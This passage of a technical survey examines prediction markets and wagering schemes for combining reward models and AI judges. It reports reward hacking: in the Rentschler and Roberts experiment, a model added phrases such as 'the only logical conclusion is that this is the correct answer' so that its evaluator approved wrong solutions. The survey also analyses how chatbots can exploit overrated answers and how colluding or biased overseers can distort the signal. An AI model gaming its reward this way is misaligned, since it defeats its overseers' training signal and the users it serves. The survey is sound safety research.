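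Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, to judge whether radio channels were busy or idle. They ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. Their rule had the highest "win rate" of the methods tested, which included Hedge and the median. They define win rate as the fraction of test questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong, so it ignores questions that only the original gets right. Unlike many judgements of chatbots, this task has a definite answer that the system can check later.

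Hedge did badly in these experiments, and Hao and Duan blame strategic misreporting. The incentive to misreport looks too small to explain the poor results. With 50 labellers, 500 rounds and Hao and Duan's learning rate, a labeller who believes 0.8 maximises its expected weight under Hedge by exaggerating to about 0.81 at most.

Hao and Duan also claim a √T bound for asking one labeller per round, but their proof wrongly replaces 1/N with 2β/N as an upper bound. That step is valid only if β is at least 1/2, and they choose a β that shrinks towards zero. In their rule, β is a floor under every labeller's weight. If even the best labeller makes some errors, all the weights eventually fall close to this floor, and the system picks labellers almost equally often. With five labellers, one with an average loss of 0.1 and four with 0.4, this happens within the first half of a million-round run.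 The regret then grows in proportion to T.

### When verification is sometimes wrong

The original model assumes that a correct answer is available after every round. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan let each verified answer be wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the prompts and reports. A labeller's best report then moves towards 0.5 by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, a labeller who believes the probability is 0.9 should report 0.82. The bound on average regret per round rises by 2ε. Here that is 0.2, again close to the 0.25 lost by always reporting 0.5.

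Independence is the critical assumption. If the panel has a consistent bias, overseers who want influence should report what it will say.

Hao and Duan also show that a more accurate newcomer will eventually overtake an established labeller, though it can take a long time. If the newcomer starts with a tenth of the labeller's weight and its average loss is 0.1 lower, their bound allows up to about 1,600 rounds for this when N is 10 and T is 10,000.

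### Collusion and extra accounts

These proofs cover only an overseer acting alone. Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, two overseers who disagree can gain by agreeing to submit the same report. Suppose X and Z, who believe 0.9 and 0.2, both report 0.55. Their combined squared error falls by the same amount whichever answer wins. With equal starting shares and η = 0.5, their joint share is 0.014 higher than if they had reported honestly, and Y's share is lower by the same amount. The weighted average of the reports is still 0.567, so the developer sees no immediate change in the price. But because X and Z submit the same report, their scores no longer show which of them is the better judge.

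The Kelly market doesn't reward this kind of pooling, because the pair's combined wealth after a verdict depends only on their wealth-weighted average report, which pooling leaves unchanged. Colluders who share their winnings can still exaggerate together if they want to maximize their expected share.

One person may also control several accounts. Splitting existing money among accounts that make the same report brings no advantage under either rule, since the accounts together gain or lose what one account would have. The danger comes from giving every new account the same starting share. If one of three overseers opens seven more accounts before the start, that person controls eight accounts out of ten and 80% of the early price. The Fixed Share tax makes this worse, because it divides the pool equally among accounts after every settlement. (Limiting false identities requires some control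 over who can join.)

### Overseers who want a particular verdict

An overseer may care more about one answer than about its future influence. Suppose it holds 10% of the money and believes A has a probability of 0.5, as everyone else reports, but wants the chatbot to learn A. Reporting 0.9 raises the price from 0.50 to 0.54. In the Kelly market, the overseer can expect to lose about 6% of its share by lying this way. Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, with η set for ten overseers and 10,000 comparisons, the expected loss is only 0.2%. That rule updates shares slowly, which protects honest overseers from bad luck but also reduces the penalty for lying.

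Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, an overseer that benefits from moving the price always gains from a small enough lie, because the lie's effect on the price grows in proportion to its size, while the expected loss grows with the square of its size. The overseer loses nothing by lying if it knows that nobody will audit the comparison, or if it expects to leave before its share matters again.

Hao and Duan motivate their work with labellers who want to shift the model towards their own preferences, but their proof covers only how much weight these labellers accumulate, not how they use it.

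## Does matching the best reward model prevent reward hacking?

Even if every component reports honestly and the market does as well as the best of them, a chatbot trained on the price can still learn to exploit it. The regret bound limits the market's total loss over the audited answers. But training pushes the chatbot towards the answers with the highest prices, and some answers have high prices only because the components are wrong about them.

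### Searching for overrated answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 candidate answers to a prompt, and the market prices each one at its estimated chance of passing an audit by the panel. It prices 990 of them correctly, all below 0.99. Every component gives the other ten a 0.99 chance of passing, but the panel would reject them all. The log loss on each of those ten is about 4.6 nats, so if the panel audited answers at random, they would add only about 0.046 nats per answer to the market's average loss. But a developer who uses the highest-priced answer will always get one of the ten. The market's regret on those ten answers is zero, because its best component also gives them 0.99.

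The danger grows with the number of candidates. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being overrated, meaning that the market prices it above every ordinary answer but it never passes. Ordinary answers have true chances of passing spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the market prices them correctly. The highest-priced of n candidates then passes with probability 0.99^n × n/(n + 1). The first factor is the chance that no candidate is overrated, and the second is the average chance of passing for the best of n ordinary answers.

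| Candidates | Chance that at least one is overrated | Chance that the chosen answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as the number of candidates n grows, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once. If quality rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. They give a method for finding it from answers whose true quality is known, which audits could supply. In the example, the threshold is about one over the square root of the overrated share, or ten candidates. If only 0.01% of answers were overrated, the developer could choose among 100 candidates and the chosen answer would pass 98% of the time.

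In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot plays a similar role to n. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to this training problem. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. Overrating an answer by one point therefore gives it an extra factor of e^(1/λ) before rescaling. If 1% of the original answers are overrated by one point and all answers would otherwise get the same reward, the overrated ones make up 2.7% of answers after training with λ = 1, 6.9% with λ = 0.5 and 99.6% with λ = 0.1.

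### Low average error is not enough

This problem affects any learned reward. Lukas, writing on LessWrong about a 2025 paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, asks when a small average error in a reward model guarantees that a system trained on it will behave well. The guarantee holds if the reward model's training data can include every possible answer and its average error is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the frequency of the rarest answer in the data. A chatbot can write so many different answers that the permitted error is far too small to achieve.

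The guarantee fails at any given average error if some harmful way of answering makes up a smaller fraction of the data than that error, because a reward model could overrate those answers and still look accurate. Lukas's example is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Collecting different data may not help. If there are more than 100 such styles with no answers in common, at least one must make up less than 1% of any dataset, so an average error of 1% would never be enough for a guarantee. The paper has similar results for training with a drift penalty.

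These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low average error can be dangerous. They don't show that ordinary training is likely to produce such a model, and Lukas notes that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. Still, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It calls a reward hackable if a change that raises it can ever lower the true reward, and finds that a reward must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise.

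Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons. Training can improve average quality by at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K measures in nats how far training moves the chatbot from its original behaviour, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a K of about 5.9. With 300,000 comparisons, and even with p = 1, the logarithm is 13.3. The improvement therefore can't exceed 5.2σ, however hard the developer optimises. Ten times as much data raises the limit only to 5.6σ.

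Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship by using a large reward model as the ground truth and training smaller ones on its choices. The relationship explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. If audits resemble other preference data in this respect, a developer would need many more audits to support slightly more optimisation.

Reward hacking by very capable systems could have much worse consequences than padded answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Designing a reward that avoids this would take an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.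 Audits change the weights in a market price, so the price is not quite a fixed reward. But if the components are fixed, changing their weights can only move the price among the judgements they already make.

### What the regret bound still offers

The regret bound holds even if an adversary chooses the questions, and a chatbot that searches for overrated answers acts much like such an adversary. A component that rates an exploit correctly gains influence quickly if the panel audits that exploit. Suppose ten components have equal money. Nine give the exploit a 0.99 chance of passing and the tenth gives it 0.1, so the price is 0.90. After the panel rejects one such answer, the tenth component has 91% of the money, and the price of the next similar answer falls to 0.18.

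If all ten components give the exploit a 0.99 chance, the rejection moves no money between them, so later answers of the same kind keep the same price. To fix this, the developer would have to retrain a component on the rejected answers or add a new one, such as a specialist that bets only on answers it flags as likely exploits.

The weights also stay the same if the panel never audits the exploits. Suppose the panel audits one answer for 2% of prompts. If it audits the answer the developer uses, and that answer is always an exploit, it finds the first exploit after 50 prompts on average. If it instead picks at random from 1,000 candidates, ten of which are exploits, the average is 5,000 prompts. But auditing only the answers the developer uses misses good answers that the components score too low.

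*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes a compromise called envelope sampling. It samples answers from a chatbot already optimised against the judge, but gives extra weight to answers that this chatbot rarely gives. In an illustration, samples from the original chatbot missed errors on answers it seldom gives, while samples from the optimised chatbot missed good answers that training had steered it away from. Envelope sampling found both kinds of error. The method suits markets where a program places the reward models' bets, because strategic traders might distort prices to influence which answers the panel checks.

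### Errors that averaging leaves behind

By 2023 researchers knew that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues showed that combining them helps. Eisenstein and others found that it helps more when the models already differ before their final training on human preferences, but that a chatbot can still exploit failures they all share.

Afrin and Shihab analyse these shared failures mathematically. Suppose J judges make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

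v = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, v approaches ρσ² instead of zero. The judges' disagreement reflects only the part of their errors that averaging cancels, so their scores alone can't reveal the shared part.

If a developer picks the highest-rated of K candidates, its average rating exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and K = 1,000, this limit is 3.7 for one judge, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for an unlimited number. If the errors were independent, the limit for five judges would be 1.7. The calculation assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, which may not be true of exploits.

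Matching the best component therefore has a drawback. The Kelly market moves money towards the best component, and once that component has nearly all the money, the price contains all of its individual errors. In the example, the limit rises from 2.9 back to 3.7 unless the winning component's errors are smaller than the others'.

Afrin and Shihab's experiment gives some support to this concern. Five judges rated 32 candidate solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The judge that did best on separate problems overstated the quality of its chosen answers by 0.10 more, on the researchers' scale, than the judges' plain average did. Its choices were right 7.5% of the time, against 10% for the average, but with 120 test problems that difference is inconclusive. The small language model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right, so the judges had few correct solutions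 to choose from. None of the other ways of combining the judges clearly beat the plain average at choosing answers.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for chatbots fully optimised against the average of n reward models, assuming the same random training process produces each model independently. As n grows, the chatbot's true quality approaches that of a chatbot trained on the average reward this process produces, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, this limit is as good as training on the true reward, but if the process is biased, the chatbot ends up optimising the biased reward. The guarantee is also weak when the drift penalty λ is small. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the worst-case constant multiplying the reward error is about five billion.

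Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed this kind of failure in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An evaluator was given each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was its log probability for "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But when training continued far beyond this, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

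Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded even when the solutions were wrong.

Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it for 1% worked almost as well. This is encouraging, but the true answers in the experiment affected the reward itself, while an audit verdict in the proposed market comes after the chatbot has trained on the price and affects only the weights. A developer could imitate the experiment by setting aside a few answers until the panel has judged them, then training the chatbot on the verdicts instead of the prices.

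### A market of similar traders

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured shared errors in an LMSR market with b = 100. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chatbot, with $100 each. They bet on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with three rounds of trading per question. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. A trader bought shares in its preferred answer if its stated confidence was above the price, and spent more when the gap was larger. Traders kept their winnings for later questions, so accurate ones could gain influence.

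The market was right 67.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The experiment therefore shows no benefit from trading but doesn't establish that trading did harm. Markets with 5 to 40 traders all scored between 66% and 70%.

The correlation between two traders' errors was 0.70. By the formula applied earlier to Kohli's judges, the average of N forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ is only as reliable as the average of

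N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. This follows from the variance formula above. Ten traders with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent forecasters, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ = 2. With a correlation of 0.70, ten traders count as about 1.4. (A market doesn't weight everyone equally, so Begin and colleagues use the formula as an approximation.)

Using different models helps somewhat. Across four model families, the average correlation between traders from different families was 0.40, at which ten traders would count as 2.2 independent traders. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy. Making the models' answers more random lowered it to 0.21 but reduced individual accuracy to 62%.

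Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to training on human preferences. They compared Tulu 3 models before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. However, the larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. A developer who avoided preference training would get more varied traders, but they might also be less accurate.

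The experiment may understate what a market can do. The traders were usually 90–100% confident, though they were often wrong, and they followed a rule of thumb instead of placing Kelly bets. TruthfulQA's focus on misconceptions may also have made their errors unusually similar.

The effective number of forecasters also doesn't measure how often all the judges fail at once, which is important for reward hacking. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that the correlations between pairs do not determine this. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three might never be wrong at once, or they might all be wrong a quarter of the time.

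Joint failure is much more common on some tasks than on others. For 5.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, every model tested gave a wrong answer. On each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models was right. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Reweighting the judges cannot correct an error that all of them make, and those are the errors a chatbot can exploit most reliably.

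### Can a group beat its best member?

A group can do better than its best member if the members' errors point in different directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, where several AI providers have different goals and none fully shares the user's. Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's. If u is the user's utility and U_i is provider i's, there must be weights w_i that are not negative and add up to one, and a constant c, such that

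|Σ w_i U_i + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world.

In their example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's objective includes patients' recovery but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company sponsors a model, these biases cancel out when the objectives are averaged.

Suppose the user tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves them best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. If the user did worse than that, any provider could win them over by offering such a model, which would raise the user's utility by more than 2ε. The weighted average of the providers' utilities would also rise, because it stays within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant. At least one provider would therefore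 gain by making the offer, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

The providers in this kind of competition care about what the user does and can change their models to influence it, whereas a fixed reward model in a betting market can't respond to competition. But the assumption about weighted averages is relevant to both, and Collina and colleagues tested it. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios using 100 rewordings of one prompt, and tried to match the ratings it gave with the original wording. The best weighted average had about 52% less mean squared error than the best single rewording. In a similar test on films, with average human ratings as the target, the reduction was 71%, although the unweighted average did worse than the best single rewording.

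The right weights can therefore make a large difference, but Collina and colleagues found them by fitting to known ratings. A Kelly market wouldn't find these weights because it converges on the best member. Soft-Bayes could approach them with enough audits.

The theorem requires the weighted average to be close to the user's utility for every outcome that competition could lead to, but these tests measured average error. A blend could predict film ratings well on average and still greatly overrate a few films, which a system trained on it would recommend.

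## Have such markets been tried with reward models or AI judges?

Researchers have used reward models or question-answering language models to build systems with some features of the proposed market. One of these systems is called a market but involves no bets, and another works much like a market under a different name.

### Choosing one reward model at a time

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice among reward models as a bandit problem. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one option and receives only that option's result, so it has to balance using the best option so far against trying the others.

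LASeR chooses among four reward models with 7 billion parameters each. For every batch of 16 prompts, an algorithm called LinUCB estimates how well each reward model will do on prompts of that kind. It adds a bonus for reward models it has rarely tried on such prompts and picks the one with the highest total. The chosen reward model scores 30 of the chatbot's answers to each prompt. LASeR uses these scores to pair better answers with worse ones, trains the chatbot on the pairs and updates LinUCB's estimates.

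There is no audit. Instead, a reward model gets more credit when the chatbot's training loss on its labels is lower. The main part of this loss, for one pair, is

ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m measures how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the answer labelled better and away from the other one. If m is 1, the loss is 0.31. If the reward model had labelled the same pair the other way round, m would be −1 and the loss 1.31. A reward model therefore earns credit for labels that fit the direction in which the chatbot is already moving, or that the chatbot learns easily. "Longer is better" is an easy rule to learn, so a reward model with that bias could do well.

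Nguyen and colleagues argue that the chatbot can already tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, so a low loss suggests that the labels are consistent and informative. That is plausible early in training, but the feedback is not independent of the reward models being judged. LASeR resembles a market only loosely at best, because it shifts influence according to results but has no bets or outside verdict.

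The table gives the average accuracy of a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on three tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Source of the training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32% |
| Only the pairs on which the reward models agree most | 75.41% |
| The reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard | 74.87% |
| A random reward model for each batch | 74.74% |
| Weighted average of all four, with learned weights | 74.05% |
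| Plain average of all four | 73.65% |

On open-ended prompts, GPT-4o preferred the answers of a chatbot trained with LASeR 72.7% of the time over those of a chatbot trained on the plain average. Training with LASeR also took half as long, because it runs only one reward model per batch.

The learned weighted average is the closest of these methods to training on a market price. After each batch, it updates the reward models' weights with the multiplicative weights algorithm, which is closely related to Hedge. It did slightly better than the plain average but worse than the top-ranked reward model on the leaderboard. This is weak evidence about markets because the result depends on what determines the weight updates, and in the proposed market audit verdicts would determine them.

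### Starting from human labels

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) found that LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. Their own system, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of answers. To give it a starting point, they ran four reward models on 50,402 human-labelled pairs and recorded which ones agreed with the human choice. They then trained a small language model on these records to predict which reward model to trust on a new pair.

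During the chatbot's training, BayesianRouter uses Thompson sampling to choose among reward models. It keeps a probability distribution over how useful each reward model is for a given kind of pair, draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the model with the highest draw. A reward model with an uncertain record sometimes gets a high draw, so the system keeps trying it. The human labels, which are independent of the reward models, set the initial distributions. Later updates use the chatbot's training loss, as in LASeR.

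Wu and Lu measured how much each kind of feedback contributes by replaying 2,939 human-labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 as if they came up during training. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four reward models judged correctly, so choosing a correct model every time would score 100%.

| Method of choosing | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random reward model | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
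| Majority vote | 85.64% |
| BayesianRouter with training loss only | 85.68% |
| Best single reward model | 87.65% |
| BayesianRouter with earlier human labels only | 87.92% |
| BayesianRouter with both | 88.23% |

The human labels account for most of the improvement. Training loss alone beat random choice by 1.2 points but fell 2 points short of the best reward model. The full system beat the best reward model by 0.58 points, or about 17 pairs.

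Training loss became more useful when Wu and Lu compared reward models on the same pair, giving the chosen model credit if its loss was no higher than the average for all four. This removed the effect of some pairs being harder than others, and accuracy rose from 85.68% to 87.72%, about level with the best reward model. The comparison requires running every reward model on every pair, which BayesianRouter is designed to avoid. A market makes the same comparison automatically, since its members bet on the same question.

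In full training runs, BayesianRouter did better than each individual reward model on all five benchmarks, though often only slightly. On school mathematics problems, the chatbot trained with BayesianRouter scored 75.7%, compared with 74.5% for the best individual reward model and 74.2% for majority voting. LASeR did worse than the best individual reward model on all five benchmarks, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had found that it beat each of theirs. LASeR's advantage evidently depends on the reward models and the chatbot.

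BayesianRouter isn't a market either, but a developer could adapt its first step. Before training the chatbot, the developer could replay a set of human-labelled pairs through a betting market, so that each reward model starts with wealth based on its record on those pairs.

### Language models that stake money on their answers

A system called WALLA comes much closer to a market. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed it for language models that belong to different companies and may exaggerate their confidence to gain influence. Each model submits a forecast and a stake, w. The combined forecast is the average of the forecasts, weighted by stake. Once the correct answer is known, the model receives

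w × (s − b − cw),

where s is the score of its own forecast under a proper scoring rule, b is the stake-weighted average score of the other models, and c is a positive constant that the organiser sets.

If a model's expected advantage over b is d, its expected payout from staking w is wd − cw². This is largest when w = d/(2c), so the best stake is proportional to the expected advantage. A model whose expected advantage is negative should stake nothing. Suppose c is 0.5 and the expected advantage is 0.2 for X, 0.1 for Y and negative for Z. Then X stakes 0.2, Y stakes 0.1 and Z stakes nothing. If X and Y make their usual forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, the combined probability of A is 0.8.

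A model's forecast affects its payout only through its score s, so reporting honestly maximises its expected payout whatever the others do. Under the older rule that Freeman and colleagues borrowed, the benchmark also includes the forecaster's own score. A forecaster that can choose its stake then has a reason to bet either nothing or the maximum, so stakes only roughly indicate who knows more.

In WALLA's first version, a model that knows nothing can profit whether or not an event happens by submitting the average of the others' forecasts with a small stake. Suppose two other models with equal stakes give the event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If it happens, their squared errors average 0.13, while a forecast of 0.7 has an error of 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their errors average 0.53, and the error of 0.7 is 0.49. The older rule has the same flaw. Luo and colleagues fix it in a second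 version, which sets b to the score of the others' average forecast. The drawback is that a model can then gain when another model's forecast improves.

The organiser may have to pay out more than it collects. Its loss on one question is at most R²/(4c), where R is the difference between the best and worst possible scores. This limit holds however many models take part and however much they stake. For squared error on a yes-or-no question, R is 1, so with c = 0.5 the limit is 0.5. A larger c lowers the limit but makes every model stake less.

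Unlike in the Kelly market, a model's stake in WALLA does not depend on its past winnings. Luo and colleagues left the language models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set its stake based on the model's internal state. The network has to learn from the payouts when to stake more. Luo and colleagues also link wagering to Bayesian averaging and regret bounds, but that analysis applies to a different rule, under which honest forecasters reinvest their winnings.

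The tests combined four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. The table shows their accuracy on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school science (ARC-Challenge).

| | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.45% | 85.15% | 87.39% |
| Best single model | 79.77% | 87.18% | 90.43% |
| WALLA, first version | 81.17% | 86.78% | 89.89% |
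| Central network with access to every model's internal state | 82.66% | 87.09% | 90.35% |

WALLA did better than the plain average on all three tests, but it beat the best single model only on the medical questions. On the other two tests, it scored about half a point below Gemma-2-9B, the best single model on both. Because a different model was best on the medical questions, a developer who didn't know in advance which model to choose would still gain from using WALLA.

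The stakes helped much more when the models had different information. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about research findings. For each question, one copy chosen at random also saw the relevant abstract. That copy alone would be right 87.6% of the time, and a copy without the abstract 63.1%. The plain average was right 67.2% of the time, and WALLA 87.1%.

Another test used forecasting questions on which good evidence made a model less certain. Weighting the models by confidence favoured the uninformed ones and did worse than a plain average. WALLA gave the informed model the largest weight every time, but with twelve models, the combined weight of the others still pulled the final forecast away from the informed model's.

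These bets were settled by correct answers that did not depend on any of the models. A reward model that outputs probabilities could bet in the same way, with audit verdicts in place of the correct answers. Luo and colleagues did not use the combined forecasts to train anything, so their tests do not show what happens when a chatbot searches for answers that those forecasts overrate.

### An LMSR market with divided information

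A market maker lets traders build on the information in earlier trades, but only if they can work out what those trades mean. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can do this in a true LMSR market with b = 100. Three AI traders started with £1,000 each and traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds in total. In each market, they traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The traders knew different facts, and together they always knew enough to work out the answer.

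Galanis used eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 12 teams. They took part in 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Each trader knows | The answer is yes if | Actual facts | Median final probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are true | All true | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are true | The last trader's is false | Nearly 1 |
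| Hard | One fact | All three are true | All true | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true | All true | 0.50 |

In the easy market, the first trader knows that one fact is true. The probability that at least one of the other two is true is 0.75, so the trader should move the price to 0.75. The second trader can infer from this price that the first trader's fact is true. It also knows that its own fact is true, so it should move the price to 1.

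The very hard market requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. Trader 1 knows that facts 2 and 3 are true but not whether fact 1 is, so it should set the price at 0.5. The other traders can then rule out that facts 2 and 3 are both false, because trader 1 would have set the price at 0. Trader 2 knows that facts 1 and 3 are true and should also leave the price at 0.5. If fact 3 were false, trader 2 would have known from trader 1's price that fact 2 was true, and would have moved the price to 1. Trader 3 can therefore infer that fact 3 is true, and because it already knows that facts 1 and 2 are true, it should move the price to 0.

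Galanis uses a theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky to show that fully rational traders would find the answer at all four levels. The AI traders usually failed at the last level, a version of a well-known logic puzzle. They could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but showed no sign in their comments of recognising it in the market.

Some markets also failed badly, which the medians don't show. Across the 1,772 markets, the median log loss of the final price was 0.089 nats but the mean was 5.18. In more than 19% of the very hard markets the loss exceeded 20 nats, which means the final price gave the right answer a probability of less than about two in a billion. By the LMSR formula, traders must spend at least £1,880 of their combined £3,000 to move the price that far. Smaller budgets or a larger b would therefore have prevented losses of that size. More capable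 teams had fewer of these failures, although their typical market was no more accurate.

Letting the traders post public comments, giving them more rounds, telling them to plan ahead or describing the results of earlier markets to them made no clear difference to accuracy. The traders withheld information in their comments, but not in a way that suggested planning. In nine-round markets they revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even though the market ended only after round 9. Theory predicts that traders who can return will strategically delay revealing information, but this may be less of a problem with models like these, at least until they plan better.

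In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models combined the information more often than the earlier models at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often, but their prices tended to stay near 0.5 instead of strongly favouring the wrong answer. That would be an improvement in a training signal, because a price of 0.5 doesn't push the chatbot towards either answer.

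The experiment is most relevant to AI overseers that have different evidence about an answer, like Alice and Bob in the earlier example. It is less relevant to judges that, like Begin and colleagues' traders, see the same evidence and share most of their errors.

### Trading in arguments

The best-known proposal to use the word "market" for AI oversight, Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), works differently. It proposes training two models to help a human answer a question. One model, the market maker, predicts the probability that the human will eventually say yes. The other, the trader, writes an argument meant to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker reads the argument and makes a new prediction, and the trader writes another argument to move that one. When the predictions stop changing, the human reads all the arguments and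 gives a final opinion. Training rewards the market maker for predicting this opinion and the trader for moving the prediction.

Developers would then use the market maker and discard the trader. If training works, the market maker predicts what the human would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

The comparison with a market comes from imagining a trader who can both bet on an event and influence it. Suppose the price of yes is 0.6 and an available argument would raise the human's probability to 0.9. A dollar spent on yes shares would then be worth $1.50. If another argument would lower the probability to 0.2, a dollar spent on no shares would be worth $2, so the trader would choose the second argument. A stable price suggests that no remaining argument would move the human much.

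The trader must maximize its reward at each step without regard to later steps. Otherwise it could earn more by releasing information gradually, as a trader in a prediction market may profit from delay. Hubinger proposes using the market maker to help check that neither model plans ahead. He sees an advantage over debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, because he expects planning across the steps of one exchange to be easier to detect than planning across separate debates.

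A human who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that false arguments could be more convincing than true ones, and hopes that letting the trader question earlier versions of itself would expose lies. A commenter on the post pointed out that the human in Hubinger's scheme can use only the arguments they actually read. In theory, honest debate can lead a judge to the answer they would reach by examining a huge tree of arguments, because the debaters only have to show the judge one branch.

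The scheme has one predictor and one source of arguments, and neither gains wealth or lasting influence from being right. It doesn't combine reward models. It settles on the final opinion of the human whose judgement it is meant to improve, so a mistake the human never corrects counts as the correct answer.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version. Two copies of the same language model played market maker and trader, without extra training. The market maker gave an answer with its reasoning and a probability, and the trader argued against it. They continued until the market maker had given ten judgements or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the gain in accuracy from the first judgement to the last, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

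| | TruthfulQA | Everyday dilemmas | Common sense | Moral intuitions | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 5 models | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen, 7 models | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama, 4 models | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on the justice questions, while OpenAI's two open-weight models each lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Performance fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

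Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate. Part of the improvement over the first answer may come from letting a model reconsider up to ten times. A comparison with a model that answers repeatedly without a trader could show whether it does. The test also leaves out the main feature of Hubinger's proposal, which is that the market maker predicts someone else's opinion. Here the market maker's own last judgement is the final answer. The system also involves no betting, so it has little in common with a prediction market.

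### What these experiments leave untested

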